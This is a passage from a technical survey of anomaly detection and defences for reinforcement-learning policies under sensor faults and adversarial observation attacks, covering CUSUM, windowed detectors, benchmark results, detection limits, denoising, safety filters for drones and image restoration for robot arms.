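A false-alarm rate that looks low for one step can be far too high for a whole episode. If each of n steps has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each normal step, and false alarms are independent, a normal episode of 1,000 steps has a 99.996% chance of containing at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a per-step rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in roughly 20,000 steps.

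Scores at consecutive steps are not independent, because an unusual but harmless situation can keep the score high for some time. Suppose scores stay almost constant for 20 steps and then change to a new, independent value. An episode of 1,000 steps then has only 50 independent chances of a false alarm, and a per-step rate of 1% gives a rate of about 40% per episode, which is lower than with independent steps but still far too high. The 0.005% limit is safe however the scores are correlated, because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the number of steps times the rate per step, which here is 5%.

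A threshold this strict is hard to calibrate. Mittag and colleagues used 20 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each to set their threshold, or at most 20,000 steps in total. Only about one normal score should exceed the required threshold in that much data, so the threshold would depend almost entirely on the most extreme score. A more direct method is to take the highest score from each normal episode and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. This automatically accounts for correlation between scores within an episode, but it needs many episodes because each one contributes only one maximum.

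A higher threshold also delays the alarm or prevents it. The detector with the best average AUROC in the July benchmark, 0.874, used the highest score from separate normal data as its threshold. Its alarms came an average of 272 steps after the fault began; a delay of 334 steps meant that no alarm came before the episode ended. Its scores usually separated faulty steps from normal ones but seldom passed the threshold in time to be useful.

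Tests on isolated steps can hide how often a detector would raise a false alarm over a whole episode. Pintor and colleagues calculated their AUROC figures from one random step per driving episode, which avoids counting similar steps repeatedly. They then ran one of the detectors at every step, with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, and stopped the car at the first alarm. Crashes under attack fell sharply. But episodes lasted up to 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent across steps, 98.5% of full-length normal episodes would also have ended in one. Random alarms on 10% of steps would stop the car before a crash at step 20 about 88% of the time. The lower crash rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognised the attacks, and a useful test would also measure how many normal journeys the car completed.

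## Detecting a disturbance over a sequence of steps

Slightly high scores can justify an alarm if they persist for many steps, even when no single score would. Suppose a detector's normal scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a disturbance raises their average to 1. A single score of 1 is common even without a disturbance. Over 25 steps, the disturbance adds an average of 25 to the total, while the total's standard deviation is only √25 = 5.

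### Adding up weak scores with CUSUM

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, describe the best possible test for someone who knows the distributions of both normal and disturbed measurements. For each measurement, the test takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. It adds up these log-likelihood ratios and compares the total with a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a disturbance moves the mean from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

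δ × (x − δ/2)

A score above δ/2 is therefore evidence of a disturbance, and a score below δ/2 is evidence against one.

A detector does not know when a disturbance will begin. If it kept a running total from the start of the episode, a long normal period would push the total far below zero, and a later disturbance would have to make up the difference before causing an alarm. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, therefore never lets the total fall below zero:

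S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when the total S_t reaches a threshold h. For example, with k = 0.5, scores of 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9 take S_t from 0 to 0.9, then 0.6, then 2.0.

Suppose the mean score shifts from 0 to 1, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Before the shift, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per step until it reaches zero. After the shift, it rises by 0.5 per step on average, so the alarm comes after about 10 steps. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives k = δ/2 as the best choice for detecting a shift of δ, because it has the shortest average delay for a given average time between false alarms. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones.

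If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings cause a false alarm about once in 940 normal steps. A threshold on single scores must be about 3.07 to match that rate, and it then takes 52 steps on average to detect the same shift. CUSUM loses its advantage when the disturbance is large. If the mean jumps to 4, the single-score threshold usually raises an alarm at the first step, while CUSUM takes about two steps.

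This version detects only a rise. To detect shifts in either direction, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses two sums, one for positive deviations and one for negative ones.

CUSUM works well for detecting slow sensor drift. Suppose the braking car predicts each distance reading from the previous one, and the residuals normally vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the range finder starts to drift by 0.1 m per step, each residual shifts by one standard deviation. CUSUM then raises an alarm after about 10 steps, when the reading is 1 m too long. Like the earlier residual detector, CUSUM misses a constant error that was present from the start.

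### Noise that changes only its pattern

Some disturbances leave the distribution of single readings unchanged. Suppose a sensor's error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently at each step. After a fault, each error has a 95% chance of having the same sign as the one before. A single error is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so no test of one reading can reveal the fault. Adding up the sizes of the errors can't reveal it either, because every error has size 1. But five consecutive errors all have the same sign about 6% of the time before the fault and 81% of the time after it.

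Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real faults are like this. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, causes a series of related errors. They generated noise Y in which each value depends on the previous one, or on the one two steps before:

Y_t = φY_(t−1) + ε_t  or  Y_t = φY_(t−2) + ε_t

Here ε is fresh random noise and φ sets the strength of the correlation. The policies first trained with uncorrelated noise. During each test episode, the noise became correlated at a random moment, but its magnitude stayed the same. With φ = 0.95, keeping the magnitude constant requires shrinking ε to about 31% of its original size. Otherwise the total noise would be about 3.2 times as large, and a detector could succeed without detecting the correlation.

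The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), one of the detectors they tested, trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. It draws random predictions from each network and uses the smallest prediction error as its score. Each score therefore depends on only two consecutive observations. Under two-step correlation, the noise in any two consecutive observations is still independent, so PEDM should have almost nothing to detect.

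Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which scores a window of ten steps. For each number in the observation, it computes many statistics of the last ten values, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between values a few steps apart. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest repeatedly splits normal data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate a new point from the rest, which is lower for unusual points. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the observation.

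A version called DEXTER+C feeds these scores into CUSUM. It sets k, the amount subtracted at each step, to the average normal score, and chooses a threshold that the total should exceed in only 1% of normal episodes. This k is lower than the theory recommends, so the total doesn't tend to fall in normal operation, and false alarms become more likely as an episode gets longer. The published procedure also resets negative totals to zero in operation but not during calibration, which makes the threshold too low. If the total behaves like an ordinary random walk, the actual false-alarm rate would be about 2%.

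### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each number in the observation. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how similar the last value is to the others:

similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the last value and the other nine, and s and σ are constants. As in DEXTER, isolation forests score the results. The work per window is fixed, so the cost of computing the statistics grows only in proportion to the length of the episode and the number of values in each observation. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train on 45 episodes of a robot-arm task, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM.

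Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise when neither of its statistics is a correlation. A short calculation suggests that both statistics measure correlation indirectly. For independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, d averages 18. If the noise has the same size but a one-step correlation of 0.95, d averages only about 4, because neighbouring values resemble each other. The standard deviation of the window mean rises from 0.32 to 0.92, because the errors no longer cancel out.

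The table shows results for medium-strength observation noise, meaning noise that reduced the reward of a policy trained with it by about 25%. Reacher is a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. The last two columns give the average number of steps before an alarm when CUSUM adds up the scores. Values near 200 mean the alarm rarely came before the end of the episode.

| Task and correlation | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | DEEDEE, AUROC | PEDM with CUSUM, steps | DEXTER+C, steps |
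|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one-step | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 133 | 13 |
| CartPole, two-step | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 | 20 |
| Reacher, one-step | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 19 | 20 |
| Reacher, two-step | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 194 | 197 |

PEDM's results on Reacher fit the explanation above. It detected one-step correlation well but did no better than chance on two-step correlation. CUSUM did not help there, since adding up scores helps only if they contain some evidence. Two change detectors from statistics, which look mainly for a change in the mean, also performed near chance on Reacher.

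Across all 12 combinations of task, noise strength and correlation, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86 and DEXTER's was 0.81. DEEDEE did better in six, worse in five and tied in one. Part of its lead may come from tuning. Aljaafari and colleagues chose σ using 100 validation episodes. Choosing it by detection performance would require examples of disturbances, whereas DEXTER needs only normal data.

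Nasvytis and colleagues report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A reported value of 0.8 can therefore mean that the disturbance lowered the anomaly scores, and an alarm for high scores would then miss it.

Windows are less useful for sudden, large disturbances. When Nasvytis and colleagues added a large constant offset to every action in CartPole, PEDM with CUSUM raised an alarm after 1.1 steps, compared with 53 for DEXTER+C. With a small offset, DEXTER+C took 44 steps and PEDM raised no alarm within 200. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

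### OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance. A DQN policy landed a simulated spacecraft using eight numbers describing the craft's position, speed, tilt and leg contacts. The detectors learned from 30 normal episodes. They were then tested on 20 episodes per disturbance, each up to 500 steps long, with the disturbance starting about a third of the way through each episode.

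Many detectors' scores drift during a normal landing, so Mittag and colleagues used time-matched scoring. For example, they compared the score at step 300 of a disturbed episode with the score at step 300 of a normal episode started from the same random seed. This made the most difference for a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate (Lyapunov divergence). Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared late steps with early ones but only 0.539 with time-matched scoring, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the timing of the steps.

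The table gives time-matched averages over the nine disturbances. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a sliding window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is in normal data | 0.730 | 163 |
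| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 146 |

CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory, which assumes that scores are independent and have a constant mean when there is no disturbance. If the mean rises during an undisturbed landing, CUSUM accumulates that rise as if it were a disturbance.

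The detector with the highest AUROC varied by disturbance, and the next table shows the best one for each. The first five disturbances change only the observations, and the other four change the spacecraft's actions or motion.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
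| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift and wider spread | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement enlarged for one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movement gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |

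A window of consecutive readings helps detect shuffling, because each reading is normal on its own but no longer fits with its neighbours. A detector can also succeed without identifying the cause of a disturbance, as happened with the stuck engine. PEDM received the action that the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out. Kernel density did better than PEDM because the fault soon pushed the spacecraft into unusual positions.

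PEDM's delays were long because of its strict alarm threshold. When every movement was enlarged, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. A short detection delay can also be misleading. When observations were delayed, the time-series detector raised its alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC of 0.533 was close to chance, so most of those alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began.

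A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many normal steps. To catch 95% of the steps with a stuck engine, kernel density would also have flagged 51% of normal steps. To catch the same share of steps with delayed observations, PEDM would have flagged 85% of normal steps. PEDM's AUROC for enlarged movements also varied with severity, from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

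The benchmark used one environment and one policy. It altered observations only in recordings of finished episodes, so the policy never acted on the altered readings. In operation, the policy's mistakes would also change later states, which might make the disturbance easier to detect. None of the nine disturbances was slow sensor drift, the case that suits CUSUM best.

### A negative result on transition irreversibility

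In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested a new idea. A large prediction error may mean that something is wrong, or only that the next state is hard to predict. They reasoned that a transition that is hard to predict forwards may also be hard to reconstruct backwards, so comparing the two directions might cancel out the shared difficulty. Their detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state s′ from s and the action a, and another to reconstruct s from s′ and a. It computes

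log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_reverse(s | s′, a)

where q is the probability density that each model gives to the observed transition. ACTI then measures how far this difference is from its normal value at the same time step, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

ACTI ranked first among fifteen detectors on four kinds of disturbance in six environments, with a mean AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. It took 1.7 microseconds per step, while PEDM took 222 and DEXTER took between 4,000 and 117,000. These results would seem to support the idea strongly if not for a further experiment.

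Mittag and colleagues also tested a control that uses only the forward model, with the same network size, time-step calibration and averaging as ACTI. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference within the statistical uncertainty, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The comparison with the reverse model therefore added no measurable benefit, and they recommend the simpler, forward-only detector.

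Other controls tested how much each part of the method contributed to performance. Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for disturbances of medium strength, but increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Calibrating each time step separately added 0.009 to AUROC, and including the action added 0.010. In an earlier pilot with one policy and no time-matched scoring, including the action had appeared to add 0.09.

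Averaging helped more than any other component, which fits the theory that weak evidence accumulates. ACTI's advantage was also largest for the mildest disturbances, which give the weakest evidence. Its AUROC for these was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. For the strongest disturbances, the gap was only about 0.01 to 0.02.

To avoid favouring their own detector, Mittag and colleagues chose the disturbance strengths without looking at any detector's results and fixed the three main comparisons in advance. They also trained ten policies for each environment. A new detector that combines several changes needs a separate control for each change, because a high overall score does not show which changes helped.

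Alarm thresholds account for some other differences between the two studies. In the November study, PEDM's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, and its average delay was 12.5 steps instead of 272. The threshold may not explain the whole change, because the disturbances also differed. DEXTER+C took 132 steps, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER, but its threshold was much stricter: it was set to allow false alarms in 5% of episodes rather than on 5% of steps.

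Delayed observations were still hard to detect. Only two environments met the study's conditions for testing delays. The best AUROCs were 0.733, from PEDM in the spacecraft task, and 0.720, from DEXTER+C in a small version of Breakout.

### The limit for any detector

A limit on detection holds for every possible test, however sophisticated. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the detector receives during a normal episode, and let Q be the corresponding distribution during a disturbed one. A test raises an alarm for some set A of possible sequences, so its detection rate is Q(A) and its false-alarm rate is P(A). The difference is

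Q(A) − P(A) = the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all sequences x in A

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the sequences that are more likely under Q than under P. Its value is then half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all sequences, which is the total-variation distance between P and Q. Therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total-variation distance

If the distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, no detector can catch more than 15% of disturbed episodes. If the distance is zero, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

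The distance usually grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose a disturbance shifts independent, normally distributed readings by a tenth of a standard deviation. The distance is 0.04 for one reading, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000. A detector with 1,000 readings could therefore catch most such disturbances with few false alarms, but the harm may already have happened by then.

A similar argument limits the loss of return if the detector receives the true states and the actions that the system carries out. The return is then a function of the same sequence that the detector receives, so

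clean return − disturbed return ≤ (highest return − lowest return) × total-variation distance

If returns lie between −100 and 100 and the distance is 0.05, the average return can fall by at most 200 × 0.05 = 10. This distance compares whole episodes, whereas the bound behind training penalties compares action probabilities at single states.

This bound is reassuring only if even the best possible test would do badly. Poor detection by PEDM or DEXTER does not show that the loss is small, because a better detector might succeed. The bound also concerns averages, so a distance of 0.01 still allows an extra 1% of episodes to end in a crash.

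If the detector receives only the corrupted observations, the bound on the return no longer applies. The return depends on the true states, so it can collapse while the observations look entirely normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed that harmful perturbations can leave little or no statistical trace.

An independent sensor can help with this problem because its readings depend on the true state, whereas better analysis of the same corrupted signal cannot solve it. Suppose a disturbance raises the share of episodes in which the car comes within 5 m of the vehicle ahead from 1% to 41%. A separate proximity sensor detects 90% of these episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It would raise an alarm in about 6% of normal episodes and 40% of disturbed ones, even if the main range finder's readings looked perfectly normal.

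The second sensor must not share the first one's weaknesses. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen can produce matching errors, and an attacker who controls the connection carrying both signals can alter them together.

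## Correcting the observation, overriding the action or handing over control

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it in time. The system can repair the observation, replace it with a deliberately cautious one, restrict the policy's actions or hand control to a fallback.

In the braking example, a repair replaces the faulty reading of 21 m with the predicted 19 m. A cautious correction subtracts the largest expected error, 2 m, from every reading. This also gives 19 m here, but makes the car brake 2 m too early whenever the sensor is right. An action filter lets the policy choose an action, then replaces coasting with braking if coasting could bring the car too close. A fallback, such as an emergency braking program, takes over completely.

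| Response | Information it needs | What it needs from the policy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Enough intact data to reconstruct the true observation | Good actions on true observations | The next action |
| Cautious observation | A limit on the error, and which direction is dangerous | Safe actions when a situation looks dangerous | Early enough for the policy's own response to work |
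| Action filter | A limit on the error, and a model of what each action does | Little | While a safe action still exists |
| Fallback | Which states the fallback can recover from | Nothing after the handover | Before the system leaves those states |

### Detecting and denoising

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, repair only the observations that a detector flags and leave the policy's weights unchanged.

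The detector and the denoiser are both recurrent variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The variational kind compresses the input into a bell curve and works from a random draw, and the recurrent kind also carries over information from earlier observations. The defence has five steps:

1. Run the policy without attacks and record 10,000 or 20,000 episodes, depending on the robot.
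2. Train the detector to reproduce these normal observations.
3. Perturb the recorded observations and train the denoiser to recover the originals.
4. In operation, compare each new observation with the detector's reconstruction, and raise an alarm if any number differs by more than a threshold.
5. After an alarm, give the policy the denoiser's output. Otherwise, give it the observation as received.

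The robot never has to run under attack during training, which matters if a fall could damage it. The denoiser's loss can also include the SA penalty, which then adjusts the denoiser instead of the policy.

The tests covered four attacks on five simulated robots. Three resemble attacks described earlier: one that maximises the change in action (MAD), a search guided by a critic, and an adversary trained by reinforcement learning (SA-RL). In the fourth, the enchanting attack, a planner finds a harmful series of actions, and the attacker perturbs each observation to steer the policy towards the next one. The denoiser was trained only on the MAD and critic attacks, because these can be applied to recordings without running the robot. All four attacks perturbed observations only when the policy's own value estimate was low.

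The table gives the clean return and then the lowest return under the four attacks. TD3 is a refinement of DDPG. The ATLA policy appears to be the version with memory and the SA penalty, based on its clean returns.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3, defended | PPO | PPO, defended | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,607 / 267 | 3,506 / 2,219 | 3,206 / 217 | 3,201 / 2,615 | 3,220 / 1,761 |
| Walker2d | 4,719 / 187 | 4,712 / 4,005 | 4,007 / −38 | 3,980 / 1,393 | 3,819 / 1,430 |
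| HalfCheetah | 9,790 / 1,017 | 8,935 / 8,174 | 8,069 / 274 | 7,634 / 3,765 | 6,294 / 4,617 |
| Ant | 5,805 / −893 | 5,804 / 2,137 | 5,698 / −351 | 5,538 / 1,042 | 5,313 / 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 5,531 / 420 | 5,438 / 4,042 | 4,568 / 396 | 4,429 / 1,695 | 4,108 / 2,719 |

The defence reduced the clean return by 0% to 9%. The detector wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of normal observations, but a false alarm does little harm here because the denoiser's output is usually close to the true observation. The denoiser's average error was between 0.02 and 0.06 for each number in the observation, while the attacks could change each number by 0.075 to 0.15.

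Xiong and colleagues call their results comparable with those of adversarial training because the defended policies' lowest return was higher than ATLA's in five of ten cases. However, four of those five are TD3 policies, and ATLA trains with PPO. Among the PPO policies, the defence beat ATLA only on Hopper. The Walker2d comparison also used a larger perturbation budget than the original ATLA experiments, which probably put ATLA at a disadvantage. The results therefore support using the defence to protect a good existing policy, but they do not show that it protects better than adversarial training when both use the same training algorithm.

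The detection figures may also be optimistic. The detector missed at most 8% of perturbed observations, but the researchers tuned its threshold on attacked data, first to bring missed attacks close to zero and then to limit false alarms. A developer without examples of the attack could not tune the threshold this way.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest error left after denoising. This explains why accurate repair helps, but the constant includes the very large constant from the SA bound, so the result guarantees little in practice.

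### The adaptive test

In the results above, the attacker does not know about the defence. An attacker who does know can treat the denoiser and the policy as one network and look for perturbations that still work after denoising. The attacker can also try to avoid triggering the detector. Xiong and colleagues adapted all four attacks in these ways and compared the returns with those in the first test.

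The largest drop was 28%, which left the TD3 policy on Ant with a return of about 2,530 under the adapted MAD attack. The same policy ended with a lower return under the adapted critic attack, about 1,770, although this was a drop of 17% from 2,137.

These figures give reason to doubt the attack, because the returns rose in 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, in one case by 63%. An attacker who knows about a defence can always fall back on the original attack, so a well-run adaptive test should hardly ever give a higher return. The paper attributes the increases to the autoencoders' randomness and the need to fool two components, which make the joint attack harder. That difficulty is not a reason to trust the defence, because an attacker can often overcome such randomness by allowing for it in the search, as the adapted attacks on smoothed policies did.

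If the experiments followed the formulas printed in the paper's appendix, three of the four attacks made the detector more likely to raise an alarm. To avoid an alarm, the attacker should bring the detector's reconstruction close to the observation that the system receives. The main text describes this aim, but the formulas for these three attacks push the reconstruction as far as possible from the true observation. This tends to trigger the alarm, because the received observation differs from the true one by at most the budget. With a budget of 0.15, for example, a reconstruction that is 0.5 away from the true value is at least 0.35 away from the received one.

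The fourth attack, the trained adversary, avoids this problem because it learned against the complete system. It still raised the return in five of ten cases, which suggests that its training often stopped far from the optimum. None of the attacks was PA-AD, and later work trained thousands of adversaries for each defence. An informed attacker could therefore cause at least the 28% drop, and probably a much larger one.

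### Cautious observations compared with restricted actions

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways to use the same worst-case estimate. In each simulated episode, about 65 delivery drones fly along crossing and merging routes over a city. Each drone has a PPO policy, trained with accurate positions, that decides once a second whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones that come within 100 m of each other count as a near-collision.

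Buildings and deliberate interference can degrade satellite positioning. The study models this as

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where s is the true state, ξ is a false state chosen by an adversary, and R sets the severity from 0 to 1. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 m on each horizontal axis and 2 m/s in speed. The adversary makes other drones look farther away and less likely to collide. Headings stay correct.

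Both filters assume some severity R_max and look for the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the readings. They measure danger by a safety margin for each pair of drones:

h = ‖r‖² − 100² + α(r · v)

Here r is the relative position, v is the relative velocity, and α sets the weight given to closing speed. The product r · v is negative when the drones approach each other. With α = 5 s, two drones 150 m apart and closing head-on at 10 m/s have a margin of 22,500 − 10,000 − 7,500 = 5,000. At 20 m/s, the margin is −2,500.

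The worst case moves the two drones towards each other by R_max × 60 m each and raises their closing speed. The observation filter gives the policy this worst case as its observation and carries out whatever action the policy chooses. The action filter gives the policy the original readings and checks its choice against the worst case. It predicts the margin one second later for each of the three actions and allows those that keep at least 80% of the current margin. If the policy's choice is not among them, the filter substitutes the closest allowed action.

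The table gives near-collisions per episode with the observation filter at R_max = 0.7, from 100 episodes per setting.

| Severity R | Without filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The filter cut near-collisions by about 90% on average and raised the average smallest separation in an episode from 250 m to 375 m. It worked even at R = 1, where the errors can exceed the limit it assumes. The action filter made no statistically significant difference to the number of near-collisions, compared with using no filter, at any value of R_max.

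For example, two drones 150 m apart along one axis can appear to be 210 m apart at R = 0.5. The observation filter subtracts 84 m, so the policy acts as if they were 126 m apart and responds in time. When positioning is accurate, the same subtraction makes the gap look like 66 m, and the policy reacts to a near-collision that isn't occurring.

This false picture probably explains why near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 when nothing was wrong. A drone that slows down for no reason can let the one behind catch up. The correction formula may add to the problem, because if two drones are less than 84 m apart on an axis, it moves them past each other, so that each appears on the wrong side of the other. The rise is from about two near-collisions to eight in 100 episodes, so chance may also have played a part. But the filter with R_max = 1 also did worse than no filter at R = 0, which suggests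 that the harm is real.

Zongo and Wei attribute the action filter's failure to its short horizon. The policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, but the filter's rule is based only on the next second. One action changes a drone's speed by 2.57 m/s, so it changes the gap one second later by less than 3 m. The rule therefore has little basis for choosing between actions, and its interventions can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. At R_max = 1 and low severity, the filter overrode every action without making flight safer.

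The results for different values of α fit this explanation. The observation filter performed about equally well for every value from 1 to 20 s, because the shift in position matters most and the policy chooses the response. The action filter got worse as α rose, and at 20 s it did worse than no filter. At that setting, even two drones 300 m apart and closing at 15 m/s have a negative margin.

These results do not rule out action filters in general, because this one used a hand-written rule added after training and had only three actions to choose from. Other researchers have had more success by training the rule and the policy together. An action filter can also give a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy, if its model and error limit are right. The observation filter, by contrast, relies on the policy to respond safely to apparent danger.

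The observation filter has no detector and runs at every step, so it causes no detection delay but distorts the readings even when they are accurate. Its designers must also know which errors are dangerous. The filter always makes other drones look closer, which counteracts the adversary in the tests because that adversary always made them look farther away. An attacker who wanted to disrupt traffic could instead make them look closer, and the filter would exaggerate the error. Zongo and Wei did not measure how much longer flights take because of the extra caution.

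### Restoring camera images

There is no simple way to shift a blurred image in a cautious direction, so work on robots that use cameras has concentrated on repairing the image. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a repair module, ACO-MoE, between the camera and the policy. For each frame, a small router chooses one of several repair networks to output a corrected image. The repair networks were all trained on pairs of clean and artificially corrupted frames. In simulation, ACO-MoE also blanks out the background.

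The simulated tests switched every few steps between seven corruptions: rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light and compression. The policies used DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned model of the environment. Their average return over eight tasks was 769 with clean images, 562 with corrupted ones and 730 with repaired ones. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Repair raised the return from 13 to 699 in one running task. In a task of spinning an object with a finger, it raised the return only from 483 to 489, compared with 543 for clean images.

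General-purpose restoration networks did much worse in the same position, even after further training on the same image pairs. The best scored 547, compared with 760 for ACO-MoE on a slightly different set of tasks. But the policies had trained on images without backgrounds, while the general-purpose networks returned whole scenes, so part of the gap reflects this mismatch rather than worse repair.

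Fang and colleagues also tested ACO-MoE on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, which had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. With injected motion blur, ACO-MoE raised the number of successes from 3 to 35 in 40 trials. In a dimmed room with noise added to the camera signal, it raised them from 0 to 33 in 40. With clean images, the robot succeeded in all 40 trials with and without repair. Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time π0.5 needs to plan its next actions.

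These gains are large, but the repair network had trained on the same kinds of blur, darkness and noise. In simulation, it preserved 70% to 97% of the clean return under six kinds of corruption it had not trained on.

Repairing observations can also make performance worse. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) tested CRT, a restoration network that processes every frame. The table gives percentage success rates on ten simulated tasks.

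| Image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

CRT almost completely restored π0.5's performance under heavy lines, but it lowered the success rate under noise, which π0.5 already tolerated well. The errors that CRT introduced were apparently worse for the policy than the noise. With CRT, SmolVLA lost ten points even on clean images. In the black square test, a network cannot recover what the square hides from that image alone, so it has to guess something plausible. CRT had trained on successful runs of the same ten tasks, which makes guessing easier than it would be in an unfamiliar scene.

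Constant repair improves average performance only if images are corrupted often enough. For SmolVLA, CRT lowers the success rate by 10 points on clean images and raises it by 14 when lines cover 20% of the image, so the average rises only if more than 42% of episodes have such lines. For π0.5 with lines over half the image, the threshold is about 1%.

A detector that switches the repair on only when needed should reduce this drawback. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a robot policy called X-VLA in 300 simulated cases where noise and black patches appeared partway through a task. The detector, which needs no training, estimates noise from fine detail in the image and checks for solid black areas. If either exceeds a threshold, a standard image-processing program fills in the patches and smooths the noise.

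Without repair, X-VLA succeeded in 41% of the corrupted cases. Repair triggered by the detector added 7.0 percentage points, and constant repair added 6.7, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The detector switched the repair on for 1.4% of images in the uncorrupted runs and for every image processed after the corruption began. Constant repair did not reduce success in the uncorrupted runs, so the detector's main benefit was saving processing time. A fairer test of the detector's value would use a restorer that damages clean images, as CRT did with SmolVLA.

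Even with repair, success was 19.3 points lower than in the matching runs without corruption. Timing also limits any response that works through the observation. X-VLA plans 30 actions from one pair of camera images and carries out all of them before processing new images. If a target moves or an obstacle appears just after planning, a corrected image can't affect the robot's movements until those actions are finished. To react sooner, the system would have to cancel the remaining actions as soon as the alarm came.

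### Handing over to another controller

A fallback must be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the alarm comes one second after the sensor fails, the car travels another 20 m before braking, so even a perfect emergency brake can prevent a collision only if the sensor fails at least 60 m from the obstacle.

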